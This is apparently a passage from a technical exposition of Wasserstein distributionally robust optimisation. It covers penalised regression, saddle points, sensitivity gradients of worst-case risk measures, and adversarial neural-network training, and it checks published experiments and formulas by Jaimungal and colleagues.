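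For squared errors at $p=2$, the worst-case mean squared error is $(\mathrm{RMSE}+\varepsilon\|(\beta,-1)\|_*)^2$, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error. The robust regression therefore minimises the sum inside the square, so the penalty is added to the RMSE rather than to the mean squared error.

Quantile regression estimates the $\alpha$-quantile of $Y$ for given predictors. Its loss charges $\alpha$ per unit when the prediction is too low and $1-\alpha$ when it is too high. With the best intercept $s$, the expected loss equals $1-\alpha$ times the difference between the ES and the mean of $Y-\beta\cdot X$. This is a spread measure with weight $\alpha$ above the quantile and $-(1-\alpha)$ below it. The weight never decreases, so the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$, with

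$$\|\psi\|_q=\big(\alpha^q(1-\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^q\alpha\big)^{1/q}.$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* obtains this constant and proves that the robust and penalised regressions have the same slopes but, for $p>1$, generally different intercepts. At $\alpha=0.9$ and $p=2$ the constant is 0.3. With $\varepsilon'=\varepsilon\|(\beta,-1)\|_*$, the adversary raises errors above the quantile by $3\varepsilon'$ and lowers the others by $\varepsilon'/3$. This opens a gap at the quantile, and the robust intercept lies in the middle of it, $4\varepsilon'/3$ above the penalised regression's intercept.

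In classification, the label $y$ is 1 or $-1$ and the sign of $\beta\cdot x$ predicts it. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss $\max\{0,\,1-y\,\beta\cdot x\}$, which is zero when the prediction is correct by a sufficient margin. If the adversary can move the features but not the labels, the worst-case mean at $p=1$ is the sample mean plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$, which is the support vector machine's regularised objective. For $p>1$ this is only an upper bound, because the adversary must use part of her budget to move a well-classified point to the margin before its loss increases. Huang and colleagues identify which losses keep the penalty exact in both regression and classification. *New Perspectives on Regularization and Computation in Optimal Transport-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Shafiee, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2023) shows that related forms of regularisation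 arise even when the transport cost is not a power of a distance.

Where the equivalence is exact, robust optimisation gives the same estimator as the penalised problem. But it shows what the penalty protects against, so the norm can be chosen to suit the kinds of error the data are likely to contain.

### When the order of play does not matter

The decision maker moves first in the robust problem, which can leave her with a higher risk than if the adversary moved first. With an input ball, which does not depend on the decision, the two orders of play give the same value under fairly mild conditions. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) verifies the conditions of Sion's theorem for a related ambiguity set, assuming that the set of decisions is convex and the loss is convex in the decision. Expected loss is linear in the distribution,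 so it also satisfies the theorem's concavity condition for the adversary.

Spectral risks of a portfolio also qualify, because they are convex in the weights and concave in the distribution. In the two-asset example, the assets lose an average of 17.2 and 22.8 per cent under the model in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes. With a radius of 2, the adversary's best response to the 75/25 portfolio adds 8.5 percentage points to the first loss and 2.8 to the second, so both assets lose 25.7 per cent and moving money between them no longer reduces ES. An investor who knew this distribution in advance would choose the same 75/25 portfolio, so the portfolio and the distribution form a saddle point.

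Kuhn and colleagues call the adversary's distribution at a saddle point the least favourable distribution. If one exists, the robust decision is also the ordinary optimum for that distribution, which lies in the ball, and this makes the decision easier to justify. The robust decision may not be optimal for a distribution that is merely the worst for it. In machine learning, the least favourable distribution can also be used to generate inputs that mislead a classifier. Shafiee and colleagues give conditions under which it exists and can be computed, and in their experiments it consisted of strikingly deceptive examples.

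Equal values do not guarantee a saddle point. At $p=1$ the worst case may exist only as a limit, and then the adversary has no best distribution to choose. The two values can differ when the set of decisions is not convex. In the earlier example with two decisions and two distributions, the decision maker faced a risk of 3 if she moved first and 1 if the adversary moved first. If she can put half her money into each decision, and the adversary can mix the two distributions equally, the risk is 2 whoever moves first.

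Sion's theorem does not generally cover VaR and other non-convex measures, because combining two portfolios can give a higher risk than either has alone, so the risk is not quasi-convex in the weights. The theorem also does not apply directly to an output ball, because the ball changes with the decision. For spectral measures with an output ball of fixed radius and $p>1$, however, the adversary's best shift at each rank is the same for every decision. The adversary therefore does equally well by committing to that shift first, and the decision maker still chooses as if the model were known to be correct.

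## Gradients of the worst-case value and of the worst-case distribution

Cone programs and explicit formulas are enough for many portfolios, but not for a trading rule with thousands of parameters. The decision maker has to improve such a rule in small steps, so she needs to know which small changes lower the worst-case risk. Finding them involves several derivatives that are easy to confuse: those with respect to the radius of the ball, the position of probability mass, the parameters of a distribution, and the decision itself.

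### The radius

Write $S(\varepsilon)$ for the worst-case risk at radius $\varepsilon$. If the weight $\psi$ never decreases, $S(\varepsilon)=\rho(G)+\varepsilon\|\psi\|_q$, so the slope is $\|\psi\|_q$ at every radius and for every reference distribution. For ES at level 0.6 with $p=2$, the slope is 1.58.

The slope of a worst-case expected loss does depend on the reference distribution. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, computed it at radius zero for $p>1$. Suppose the adversary replaces the risk factors $X$ by $X+\varepsilon Y$, with $E\|Y\|^p\le1$. For small $\varepsilon$ the expected loss rises by about $\varepsilon E[\nabla f(X)\cdot Y]$, and Hölder's inequality gives the largest possible value of this expectation:

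$$S'(0)=\Big(E\,\|\nabla f(X)\|_*^q\Big)^{1/q}.$$

For the insurer with three observations and a deductible of 1, the gradient of her payment is $(1,1)$ at the first observation and zero at the other two, so with the Euclidean distance and $p=2$ the slope is $\sqrt{2/3}\approx0.816$. At a radius of 0.5, the linear approximation gives a worst-case mean of $0.5+0.408=0.908$, which agrees with the exact value to three decimals. The approximation is exact up to a radius of 0.49, where the adversary starts to move a claim from below the deductible.

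Bartl and colleagues also apply the formula to the seller of a call option in the Black–Scholes model. Her loss has slope 1 in the share price when the option pays and 0 when it doesn't. Pricing theory fixes the mean of the future share price. With the mean fixed, the slope of the worst-case value in the radius at $p=2$ is $\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$ times today's share price, where $\pi$ is the probability that the option pays. For a share price of 1, a strike of 1.2, one year to run, a volatility of 20 per cent and no interest, the option is worth about 0.021 and the slope is 0.36. A radius of 0.01 therefore adds 0.0036, or 17 per cent of the option's value. Raising the volatility to 21 per cent moves the distribution by about the same distance but adds only 0.0029. An adversary who can choose distributions outside the Black–Scholes family therefore increases the value by about a quarter more than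 one who can only change the volatility.

At positive radii, solving the adversary's problem also gives the slope. If $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the budget $\varepsilon^p$, as in the dual for expected losses, then $S'(\varepsilon)=p\lambda\varepsilon^{p-1}$ wherever the derivative exists. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses the fact that the worst-case expected loss is concave in the budget, so $\lambda$ is the slope of a line touching its graph from above. This loss need not be concave in the radius. For the insurer, $\lambda$ stays at $5/6$ while the adversary moves the claim of 0.7, but the slope in $\varepsilon$ rises from 0.816 to 1.

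In the projection formula, where the multiplier is $\lambda/p$, the slope of the worst-case value in the radius is $\lambda\varepsilon^{p-1}$. For RVaR between 0.4 and 0.8 in the five-loss example, the slope is 1.58 until the two largest losses merge at a radius of 0.32. It falls to 1.44 by a radius of 0.5, because the adversary must then use part of the radius to move the largest loss, which has no weight in this RVaR.

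Many coherent measures also have a bound on the slope that holds at every radius. *A Characterization of Law-Invariant and Coherent Risk Measures through Optimal Transport* (2025) proves that if the measure is the largest value of $E[ZX]$ over weights $Z$ whose distributions come from a given family, then two distributions at distance $\varepsilon$ differ in risk by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest $L^q$ norm of these weights.

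VaR has no such limit. All its weight sits at a single rank, so the norm that would give the slope is infinite (*Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* (2021) notes that the weight is not square-integrable). For the uniform loss at level $1/2$, the earlier result at $p=2$ is one case of a formula that Liu, Wang and Wang give for every order:

$$S(\varepsilon)=\tfrac12+(p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\,\varepsilon^{p/(p+1)}$$

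for small $\varepsilon$. The exponent of $\varepsilon$ is below 1, so the slope grows without limit as the radius shrinks. At $p=1$, a radius of 0.0001 raises VaR by 0.014, which is 141 times the radius.

This is hard to see in a sample. In the five-loss example with $p=2$, the initial slope of upper VaR at level 0.6 is only 2.24, because the adversary has to raise the whole atom at 3. With $N$ observations and a level that falls between two of them, the initial slope is $N^{1/p}$, which grows as data accumulate.

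### The position of probability mass

A small change to a distribution can reassign probability between outcomes or move the outcomes themselves. The directional derivative $d\rho(F;Q)$ from the Frank-Wolfe method describes the first kind. The first variation of $\rho$ is the function $\ell_F$ for which

$$d\rho(F;Q)=\int \ell_F(x)\,(Q-F)(dx).$$

For a distortion risk measure, differentiating $h(1-F(x))$ under the integral gives a rate of change of $\int\psi(F(x))\,[F(x)-Q(x)]\,dx$. Integrating by parts then shows that

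$$\ell_F'(x)=\psi(F(x)).$$

The first variation is defined only up to a constant, which cancels because $F$ and $Q$ have the same total mass. Its derivative in $x$ is the Wasserstein gradient, as *Model Risk Static-Hedging a Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization approach* (2026) states. This gradient describes the second kind of change, in which moving a small mass $m$ from $x$ to $x+d$ raises the risk by about $m\,d\,\psi(F(x))$.

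For ES, the first variation is $(x-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)_+/(1-\alpha)$. Adding probability has the same effect at every point below VaR, and moving mass changes ES only above VaR, where the rate is $1/(1-\alpha)$.

| Risk | First variation at $x$ | Wasserstein gradient at $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $f(x)$ | $f'(x)$ |
| Distortion risk measure | $\int^x\psi(F(y))\,dy$ | $\psi(F(x))$ |
| Rank-dependent criterion with disutility $v$ | $\int^x\psi(F(y))\,v'(y)\,dy$ | $\psi(F(x))\,v'(x)$ |
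| Variance, with mean $\mu$ | $(x-\mu)^2$ | $2(x-\mu)$ |
| Entropic, $\log E[e^X]$ | $e^x/E[e^X]$ | $e^x/E[e^X]$ |

In every row, the gradient is a function of the outcome alone. *An Elementary Proof for the Structure of Wasserstein Derivatives* (Wu and Zhang, 2017) gives a short proof that this holds whenever the risk depends only on the distribution and is smooth enough. If two states of the world produce the same loss, raising the loss slightly in either has the same effect on the risk, per unit of probability.

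A distortion measure may have no single gradient at an atom, because the rate of change depends on how the mass moves. With the weight $2u$ and the five losses, the loss of 3.5 occupies the ranks from 0.8 to 1. Raising a small part of that atom puts it at the top rank, where the weight is 2, while lowering a small part puts it at rank 0.8, where the weight is 1.6. Moving the whole atom gives the average weight, 1.8.

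The slope of the worst-case value with respect to the radius, at radius zero, is the $L^q$ norm of the Wasserstein gradient, provided the reference distribution has no atoms and the risk is regular enough. For a distortion measure the gradient is $\psi(F(X))$, and its norm is $\|\psi\|_q$ because the rank $F(X)$ is uniform. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) shows that the adversary's best small move at each outcome is proportional to the gradient raised to the power $q-1$, with its sign kept. For a distortion measure, this move is again the simple shift.

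Without regularity conditions, the gradient can give a badly wrong estimate of the worst case. For the entropic measure of the five losses at $p=2$, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius, although the gradient's norm of 1.37 would suggest that a radius of 0.01 adds only about 0.014. The gradient at the reference does not reflect the effect of mass that the adversary sends very far away. Bartl and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the gradient of the loss to grow no faster than the outcome raised to the power $p-1$.

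Sauldubois also computes the next term of the expansion. On the real line, if $T$ is the best first-order move, scaled so that $E|T|^p=1$, the worst-case risk gains

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\Big(E\big[\ell_F''(X)\,T(X)^2\big]+E\big[\partial_x\partial_y\ell^{(2)}_F(X,X')\,T(X)\,T(X')\big]\Big),$$

where $\ell_F^{(2)}$ is the first variation of $\ell_F$ and $X'$ is an independent copy of $X$. For the variance at $p=2$, $T(x)=(x-\mu)/\sigma$, so the first expectation is 2. The second is $-2E[T]^2=0$. The expansion is then $\sigma^2+2\varepsilon\sigma+\varepsilon^2$, which is the exact worst case. This is partly luck, since Sauldubois assumes a form of strict concavity that the variance lacks.

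### The parameters of a distribution

Now let the distribution $F_\theta$ depend on a parameter $\theta$. Its quantile function rarely has an explicit formula, but its derivative follows from the distribution function. If $F_\theta$ has a positive density $f_\theta$ and is smooth in $\theta$, then $F_\theta(F_\theta^{-1}(u))=u$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla_\theta F_\theta^{-1}(u)=-\frac{\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)}{f_\theta(x)}\quad\text{at } x=F_\theta^{-1}(u).$$

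When the probability of staying below $x$ falls, the quantile has to rise to restore it, and it has to rise further where the density is low. Jaimungal and colleagues use this identity for all their gradients. Weighting it by $\psi$ and changing variables from $u$ to $x$ gives the gradient of the risk in two forms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(F_\theta)=\int_0^1\psi(u)\,\nabla_\theta F_\theta^{-1}(u)\,du=-\int\psi(F_\theta(x))\,\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)\,dx.$$

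*Stochastic Approximation Methods for Distortion Risk Measure Optimization* (Jiang, Heidergott and colleagues, 2025) compares two forms of the gradient. The weighted sum of quantile derivatives still makes sense when the distortion function $h$ jumps, as it does for VaR, but it requires the density, which is hard to estimate. The integral over $x$ needs no density, but $h$ has to be smooth. The paper therefore uses quantile derivatives near the jumps and the integral elsewhere.

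Suppose a lender's losses are exponential, with mean 2 for a share $\theta$ of loans from a riskier pool and mean 1 for the rest, which come from a safer pool. Then $\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)$ is the riskier pool's distribution function minus the safer pool's. At $\theta=0$ and level 0.95, VaR is 3.00. A loss from the riskier pool is below 3.00 with probability 0.776, compared with 0.95 for the safer pool, whose density there is 0.05. VaR therefore rises at the rate $(0.95-0.776)/0.05\approx3.5$, or by 0.035 for each percentage point of riskier loans. The second form gives a rate of 7.9 for ES without dividing by a density.

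Jaimungal and colleagues warn that plain back-propagation, the automatic differentiation of the program that computes the risk, gives a wrong gradient whenever $\psi$ jumps. The lender's problem shows how this can happen. A program might hold the outcomes fixed and compute ES as

$$\int x\,\psi(F_\theta(x))\,f_\theta(x)\,dx,$$

with $\psi$ equal to 20 on the worst 5 per cent. As $\theta$ rises, more probability lies beyond the old VaR. The threshold has to rise as well, and the outcomes it passes lose their weight of 20. Automatic differentiation takes the derivative of a step to be zero, so it never registers this loss of weight. It returns 18.3 for the lender instead of 7.9.

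The warning seems too broad, though. Suppose $\theta$ moves the outcomes smoothly and leaves their probabilities alone, as when a neural network produces each loss $X_\theta$ from a random input. Then $\nabla_\theta F_\theta(x)=-f_\theta(x)\,E[\nabla_\theta X_\theta\mid X_\theta=x]$, and substituting this into the gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(F_\theta)=E\big[\psi(F_\theta(X_\theta))\,\nabla_\theta X_\theta\big].$$

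A program that sorts the outcomes, fixes the weight of each rank and differentiates only the outcomes estimates exactly this. For ES, the estimate is right in large samples despite the jump in $\psi$. The theorems behind such estimators, which Jiang and colleagues review, require the outcomes to be Lipschitz in the parameter, which can be hard to verify. For VaR, the method fails even when that condition holds, because it uses the derivative of the single outcome at the quantile, whereas the formula needs the average derivative of all outcomes at that level.

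### The decision

Suppose first that the adversary's set $\mathcal B$ does not move, as with an input ball, and write $V(a)=\max_{F\in\mathcal B}R(a,F)$ for the worst-case risk of decision $a$. A small change in $a$ also changes the adversary's best response. But $F^*$ was already the best choice, so adjusting it adds nothing to first order, and

$$V'(a)=\frac{\partial R}{\partial a}(a,F^*).$$

This is the envelope theorem. Danskin's version proves it when the set is compact, the partial derivative is continuous and the maximiser is unique. If several distributions attain the maximum, the slope of $V$ in each direction is the largest of the slopes they give, and $V$ can have a kink.

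For a portfolio, the derivative of the worst-case value with respect to each weight is the asset's average loss in the worst-case tail, which is why those losses were equal at the best mix of the two assets. If the distance is the sum of the moves, the worst-case value has a kink at equal weights. The adversary is indifferent there between moving either asset, but after a small shift of money in either direction, she does more damage by moving the larger holding.

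An output ball moves with the decision, so the change in the constraint has to enter the derivative. Put the constraint into the Lagrangian,

$$L(F,\lambda;a)=\rho(F)+\frac{\lambda}{p}\big(\varepsilon^p-W_p(F,G_a)^p\big).$$

*Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal, 2002) extended the envelope theorem to saddle points, and Coache and Jaimungal apply this extension to a ball that moves with the decision. If the saddle point is unique and the Lagrangian $L$ is smooth in $a$, then $V'(a)$ equals $\partial L/\partial a$ at the saddle point.

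A one-parameter adversary shows how much the constraint matters. Let the reference loss be $sZ$, where the decision maker chooses the scale $s>0$, and let the adversary multiply it by $1+\theta$. The distance between the two losses is $\theta s\|Z\|_p$. If $\rho(Z)$ is positive and the risk scales with the loss, the adversary uses the whole radius, so

$$\theta^*=\frac{\varepsilon}{s\|Z\|_p},\qquad V(s)=(1+\theta^*)\,s\,\rho(Z)=s\,\rho(Z)+\frac{\varepsilon\,\rho(Z)}{\|Z\|_p}.$$

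The slope of the worst-case value in $s$ is $\rho(Z)$. Differentiating only the distorted loss, with $\theta^*$ held fixed, gives $(1+\theta^*)\rho(Z)$ instead, because it omits the constraint. If $s$ rises and $\theta$ stays the same, the distorted loss leaves the ball, so the adversary has to reduce $\theta$. In the Lagrangian, the derivative of the constraint contributes $-\theta^*\rho(Z)$, which cancels the extra term.

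With the five losses as $Z$, ES at level 0.6, $p=2$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $s=1$, $\theta^*$ is 0.22, the correct slope is 3.25 and the faulty slope is 3.96. If the decision maker earns a sure premium of 3.6 per unit of exposure, she should take on more exposure, since each unit adds only 3.25 to her worst-case risk. If she relied on the faulty slope, she would take on less.

Jaimungal and colleagues include the constraint term in their formula for the outer gradient, but in their experiments they ensure that the constraint binds before each outer step and then set the term's coefficient to zero. A binding constraint normally has a positive multiplier, so this omits part of the gradient. The size of the error depends on how the adversary distorts the loss. If the adversary adds the same amount to every loss in the tail, the distorted tail moves one for one with the original and the ES gradient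 is correct, but if the adversary stretches the tail, the gradient exaggerates the effect of the decision.

When the adversary can choose any distribution, $\rho(F)$ does not involve $a$ at all, and the whole gradient comes from the constraint. Writing $x^*$ for the worst-case quantile function, for $p>1$,

$$V'(a)=\int_0^1\omega(u)\,\frac{\partial G_a^{-1}(u)}{\partial a}\,du,\qquad \omega(u)=\lambda\,|x^*(u)-G_a^{-1}(u)|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(x^*(u)-G_a^{-1}(u)\big).$$

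The function $\omega$ weights the reference quantiles in the worst-case risk, as $\psi$ does in the nominal risk. If $\psi$ never decreases, the simple shift makes $\omega=\psi$, and the gradient equals that of the nominal risk because the penalty is constant. In other cases the weights change. The table gives them for the five losses at $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$.

| Measure and ball | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 |
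|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES at 0.6, nominal and robust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| ES at 0.6, robust with fixed mean and variance | −0.54 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| RVaR from 0.4 to 0.8, nominal | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| RVaR from 0.4 to 0.8, robust | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.97 | 0.53 |
| Upper VaR at 0.6, nominal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Upper VaR at 0.6, robust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.67 |

The nominal gradient of RVaR or upper VaR gives a decision maker no reason to reduce the loss of 3.5, but the robust gradient does.

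The row with fixed mean and variance uses the ball that Coache and Jaimungal adopt so that robustness can change the decision. Those two constraints also depend on $a$, and their multipliers add terms to $\omega$. Raising the smallest loss, 0, now lowers the worst-case risk because it reduces the variance of the reference distribution, which the worst-case distribution must match. As the radius shrinks to zero, the extra terms vanish, and Coache and Jaimungal prove that their gradient then reduces to the standard non-robust gradient.

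At $p=1$ the formula for $\omega$ can give a wrong weight even when $V$ is smooth. One worst-case distribution for ES at level 0.6 moves only the loss of 3.5 and keeps the loss of 3 where it is. The distance $|x-g|$ has a kink at $x=g$, so the Lagrangian is not differentiable in the reference loss of 3. A program that treats the derivative there as zero gives that loss a weight of 0 instead of the correct 2.5.

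The best decision also changes with the radius, and Bartl and colleagues give the rate for expected losses. Write $\Upsilon(a)$ for the slope of the worst-case loss in the radius at decision $a$, and $V_0(a)$ for the nominal expected loss. If the nominal optimum $a^*$ is an interior point with an invertible second-derivative matrix, their formula amounts to

$$\frac{da^*_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\big(\nabla_a^2V_0(a^*)\big)^{-1}\,\nabla_a\Upsilon(a^*).$$

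The decision moves towards lower sensitivity, and it moves further where the nominal objective is flat. For the portfolio of two assets, whose nominal optimum is 80/20, the same calculation predicts that the first weight falls by 0.028 per percentage point of radius. At a radius of 2 percentage points, the predicted weight is 0.744 and the exact weight is 0.75. At a radius of 10, the predicted weight is 0.52 and the exact weight is 0.64, so the linear rule is reliable only for small balls.

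Bartl and colleagues also show that reoptimising the decision brings no first-order gain, since keeping the nominal optimum gives the same slope in the radius. In the two-asset example, reoptimising lowers worst-case ES by 0.16 at a radius of 2 and by 0.04 at a radius of 1. When the ball is small, a decision maker can therefore estimate her worst-case risk well without solving the robust problem.

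### The worst-case quantile function

The envelope theorem gives the gradient of the worst-case risk without requiring the derivative of the worst-case distribution. A risk manager who uses that distribution as a stress scenario may still want to know how it changes with the model. Second derivatives of the worst-case risk also depend on this change.

For a non-decreasing weight and $p>1$, the answer is immediate. The worst-case quantile function is $G^{-1}$ plus a shift that doesn't depend on $G$, so every change in a reference quantile carries over one for one. With a convex disutility $v$ and $p=2$, differentiating the first-order condition at a fixed multiplier gives

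$$\dot x(u)=\frac{\dot g(u)}{1-\psi(u)\,v''(x(u))/(2\lambda)},$$

where $\dot g$ is the change in the reference quantile and $\dot x$ the change in the worst-case one. For the squared loss in the earlier example the factor is 1.243, the same factor by which the adversary stretches the tail. The condition $\psi v''<2\lambda$, which makes the adversary's choice a maximum, also keeps the denominator positive.

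The isotonic projection needs more care because it ties quantiles together. For $p=2$ the worst case is $(G^{-1}+\psi/\lambda)^\uparrow$. Write $P$ for the operation that replaces a function by its average on each pooled block and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. As long as the blocks stay the same,

$$\dot x=P\dot g+\dot\tau\,P\psi,\qquad \tau=\frac1\lambda.$$

The number $\dot\tau$ keeps the distance at $\varepsilon$. Since the distance cannot change, $\int(x-g)(\dot x-\dot g)\,du=0$, and so

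$$\dot\tau=\frac{\int(x-g)(\dot g-P\dot g)\,du}{\int(x-g)\,P\psi\,du}.$$

In the RVaR example, the losses of 3 and 3.5 form one block at 3.68, and the loss of 2 rises to 2.87. Suppose the model's largest loss increases by 0.1. The reference losses in the block are then further apart, so pooling them uses more of the budget, and $\tau$ falls. As a result, the block rises by 0.040, less than the 0.05 from averaging alone, and the worst-case value of the loss of 2 falls by 0.019. Worst-case RVaR, the average of the two worst-case values, rises by 0.011, matching the weight of 0.53 in the table ($0.2\times0.53\times0.1$).

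For other orders $p>1$, differentiating the equation for the block value that Liu, Wang and Wang derive gives a weighted average in place of the plain one. At a fixed multiplier, a block on the ranks from $a$ to $b$ with value $z$ changes by

$$\dot z=\frac{\int_a^b|z-g(u)|^{p-2}\,\dot g(u)\,du}{\int_a^b|z-g(u)|^{p-2}\,du},$$

whenever these integrals are finite. If $p$ is above 2, the quantiles that the adversary moves furthest have the most influence on the block. If $p$ is below 2, those that she barely moves do.

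These formulas fail where blocks form or split. At a radius of 0.32, the worst-case values of the two largest losses, 3 and 3.5, just meet. Raising the model's loss of 3.5 separates them and leaves the worst-case value for the loss of 3 unchanged, while lowering it merges them and lowers that value. The worst-case quantile function therefore has different derivatives in the two directions. The worst-case risk has the same derivative in both, because at that radius the adversary does not move the loss of 3.5, so its weight $\omega$ is zero from either side.

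## Training the decision and the adversary by gradient steps

Jaimungal and colleagues use these gradients to train two neural networks in turn, one for the decision and one for the adversary.

### The algorithm

Let $a$ stand for the parameters of the decision and $\theta$ for those of the adversary. One round of training goes as follows.

1. Simulate losses $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the decision $a$. In a trading problem, each $x_i$ is the final result of a whole simulated price path.
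2. Pass each loss through the adversary's network to get a distorted loss $y_i=H_\theta(x_i)$. The network's only input is the final loss, so the ball is an output ball.
3. Compute $W_p^p$ between the two samples by pairing equal ranks.
4. Take a gradient step in $\theta$ that raises the risk of the distorted losses, with a penalty for leaving the ball. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the risk stops rising.
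5. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take one gradient step in $a$ that lowers the risk.

The penalty comes from an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier $\lambda$ with a quadratic term. For an adversary who maximises, it reads

$$L(\theta,a)=\rho(H_\theta(X_a))-\lambda c-\frac{\mu}{2}c^2,\qquad c=\big(W_p^p-\varepsilon^p\big)_+ .$$

From time to time the program raises $\lambda$ by $\mu c$ and multiplies $\mu$ by 1.5. For the five losses, with ES at level 0.6, $p=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, we start from $\lambda=1$ and $\mu=10$, as Jaimungal and colleagues do. If the adversary maximises fully each time, the distance is 0.54 at first. The first update raises $\lambda$ to 1.45, and the distance falls to 0.507. The second raises $\lambda$ to 1.56, and the distance falls to 0.501. With further updates $\lambda$ approaches its exact value of 1.58.

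The printed Lagrangian adds the two penalty terms instead of subtracting them. That sign is correct when the inner player minimises, as in the second experiment below, but it would reward a maximising adversary for leaving the ball. The reported worst cases stay close to the ball, so the code presumably used the correct sign.

The gradient in $\theta$ needs the ratio $\nabla_\theta F/f$ for the distorted loss, and neither function has a formula. A kernel estimate replaces each simulated loss by a narrow bell curve of width $b$. Differentiating the estimate gives

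$$-\frac{\nabla_\theta\widehat F(y_i)}{\hat f(y_i)}=\frac{\sum_j k_{ij}\,\nabla_\theta y_j}{\sum_j k_{ij}}=:D_i,\qquad k_{ij}=\Phi'\Big(\frac{y_i-y_j}{b}\Big).$$

So $D_i$ is just a local average of how fast the losses near $y_i$ respond to $\theta$, and back-propagation supplies each $\nabla_\theta y_j$. If $x_{(i)}$ is the original loss with the same rank as $y_i$, the gradient estimate is

$$\nabla_\theta L\approx\frac1N\sum_i\Big[\psi\big(\widehat F(y_i)\big)\,v'(y_i)-p\Lambda\,|y_i-x_{(i)}|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(y_i-x_{(i)})\Big]D_i,$$

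where $\Lambda$ is $\lambda+\mu c$ outside the ball and zero inside it. Jaimungal and colleagues found that the shape of the kernel made little difference. Wu and Jaimungal (2023), in *Robust Risk-Aware Option Hedging*, use a normal kernel with half the width that a standard rule suggests, or about 0.13 standard deviations for 1,000 losses.

If the decision randomises its actions, the program can estimate $\nabla_a G_a(x)$ without differentiating the market simulator. It needs only the derivative of the log-probability of each action. It sums these derivatives along each path and averages the sums over the paths that end with a loss of at most $x$.

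### The sign in the outer gradient

A change in the decision moves both distributions, the distorted one and the reference. Differentiating the distance in its quantile form gives

$$\nabla_a W_p^p=p\int_0^1|F^{-1}-G_a^{-1}|^{p-1}\,\mathrm{sgn}(F^{-1}-G_a^{-1})\,\big(\nabla_aF^{-1}-\nabla_aG_a^{-1}\big)\,du .$$

Each quantile derivative equals minus a ratio, $-\nabla_aF/f$ or $-\nabla_aG_a/g_a$. The bracket is therefore $-(\nabla_aF/f-\nabla_aG_a/g_a)$, with a minus sign between the ratios. Jaimungal and colleagues print a plus sign there, and Wu and Jaimungal repeat it. The sign must be minus because if a change in $a$ raises every loss, original and distorted, by the same amount, the distance doesn't change. The two terms must then cancel, but a plus sign would add them.

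The error did no harm in Jaimungal and colleagues' experiments, because their outer step leaves out the constraint term (see the previous section).

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, an investor divides money among ten assets without short positions. Asset $i$ has an expected return of $3i$ per cent. Its return varies with an asset-specific component, which has a standard deviation of $2.5i$ per cent, and a factor common to all ten assets, which has a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The investor puts a weight of 7.5 on the worst tenth of outcomes and 2.5 on the best tenth, and the Wasserstein distance has order 1. When the ball's radius is small, she holds mostly the riskier assets. As the radius grows, her portfolio moves towards equal weights. Training took about 66 minutes on one Tesla P100 graphics processor, at about 80 seconds per outer step, so the portfolio changed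 only about 50 times.

In the second experiment, an investor trades three assets over five years and tries to improve on a benchmark that keeps constant proportions in each. The inner player now minimises risk over trading strategies whose final wealth stays within a Wasserstein ball around the benchmark's. The ball limits how far the investor may stray from the benchmark and doesn't represent distrust of the model. The trained strategy moves the worst outcomes into a spike near the VaR level and stretches the best ones further out. The spike resembles the atoms that isotonic projection creates when it pools quantiles. This run also took about 67 minutes.

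The third experiment trains a trader of an asset whose price tends to return to 1. She can trade 252 times, her own trades move the price, and her holding must stay between $-5$ and 5 units. Three quarters of the way through, with a holding of $-4$ and a price of 1.25, a trader who minimises ES buys about 5 units to bring her holding close to zero. A risk-neutral trader sells one more unit, betting that the price will fall. Training took about 52 minutes. Because the two traders have different risk measures, comparing them shows the effect of risk aversion but not of the adversary.

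### Checking the allocation against the closed form

The allocation experiment has an exact answer if the adversary may choose any distribution. At $p=1$, the adversary does the most harm by using the whole radius on the worst tenth of outcomes, which lowers their average return by $10\varepsilon$.

| Radius | Average return in the worst tenth, model | Lowest possible in the ball | Reported worst case |
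|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 0.082 | −0.018 | −0.012 |
| 1 | 0.080 | −9.920 | −9.942 |

The trained adversary comes close to the exact worst case at the two larger radii. At radius 1 it overshoots by 0.2 per cent of the shift, which could be sampling error. At the smallest radius it does about half the possible damage. The average of the best tenth falls from 0.41 to 0.401, so the adversary used most of the movement allowed by the radius on outcomes that carry a third of the weight.

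The reported portfolios are harder to explain. An unrestricted adversary adds exactly $7.5\varepsilon$ to the risk of every portfolio, so the best portfolio should be the same at every radius. But the risk under the model, computed from the reported tail averages, is $-0.157$ for the portfolio trained at radius 0.001, $-0.147$ at 0.01 and $-0.133$ at 1. (It is negative because the portfolios gain on average.) The true minimum, which is easy to compute because the returns are normal, is about $-0.161$. The equal-weight limit for portfolios applies to an input ball, so it does not explain the drift towards equal weights here.

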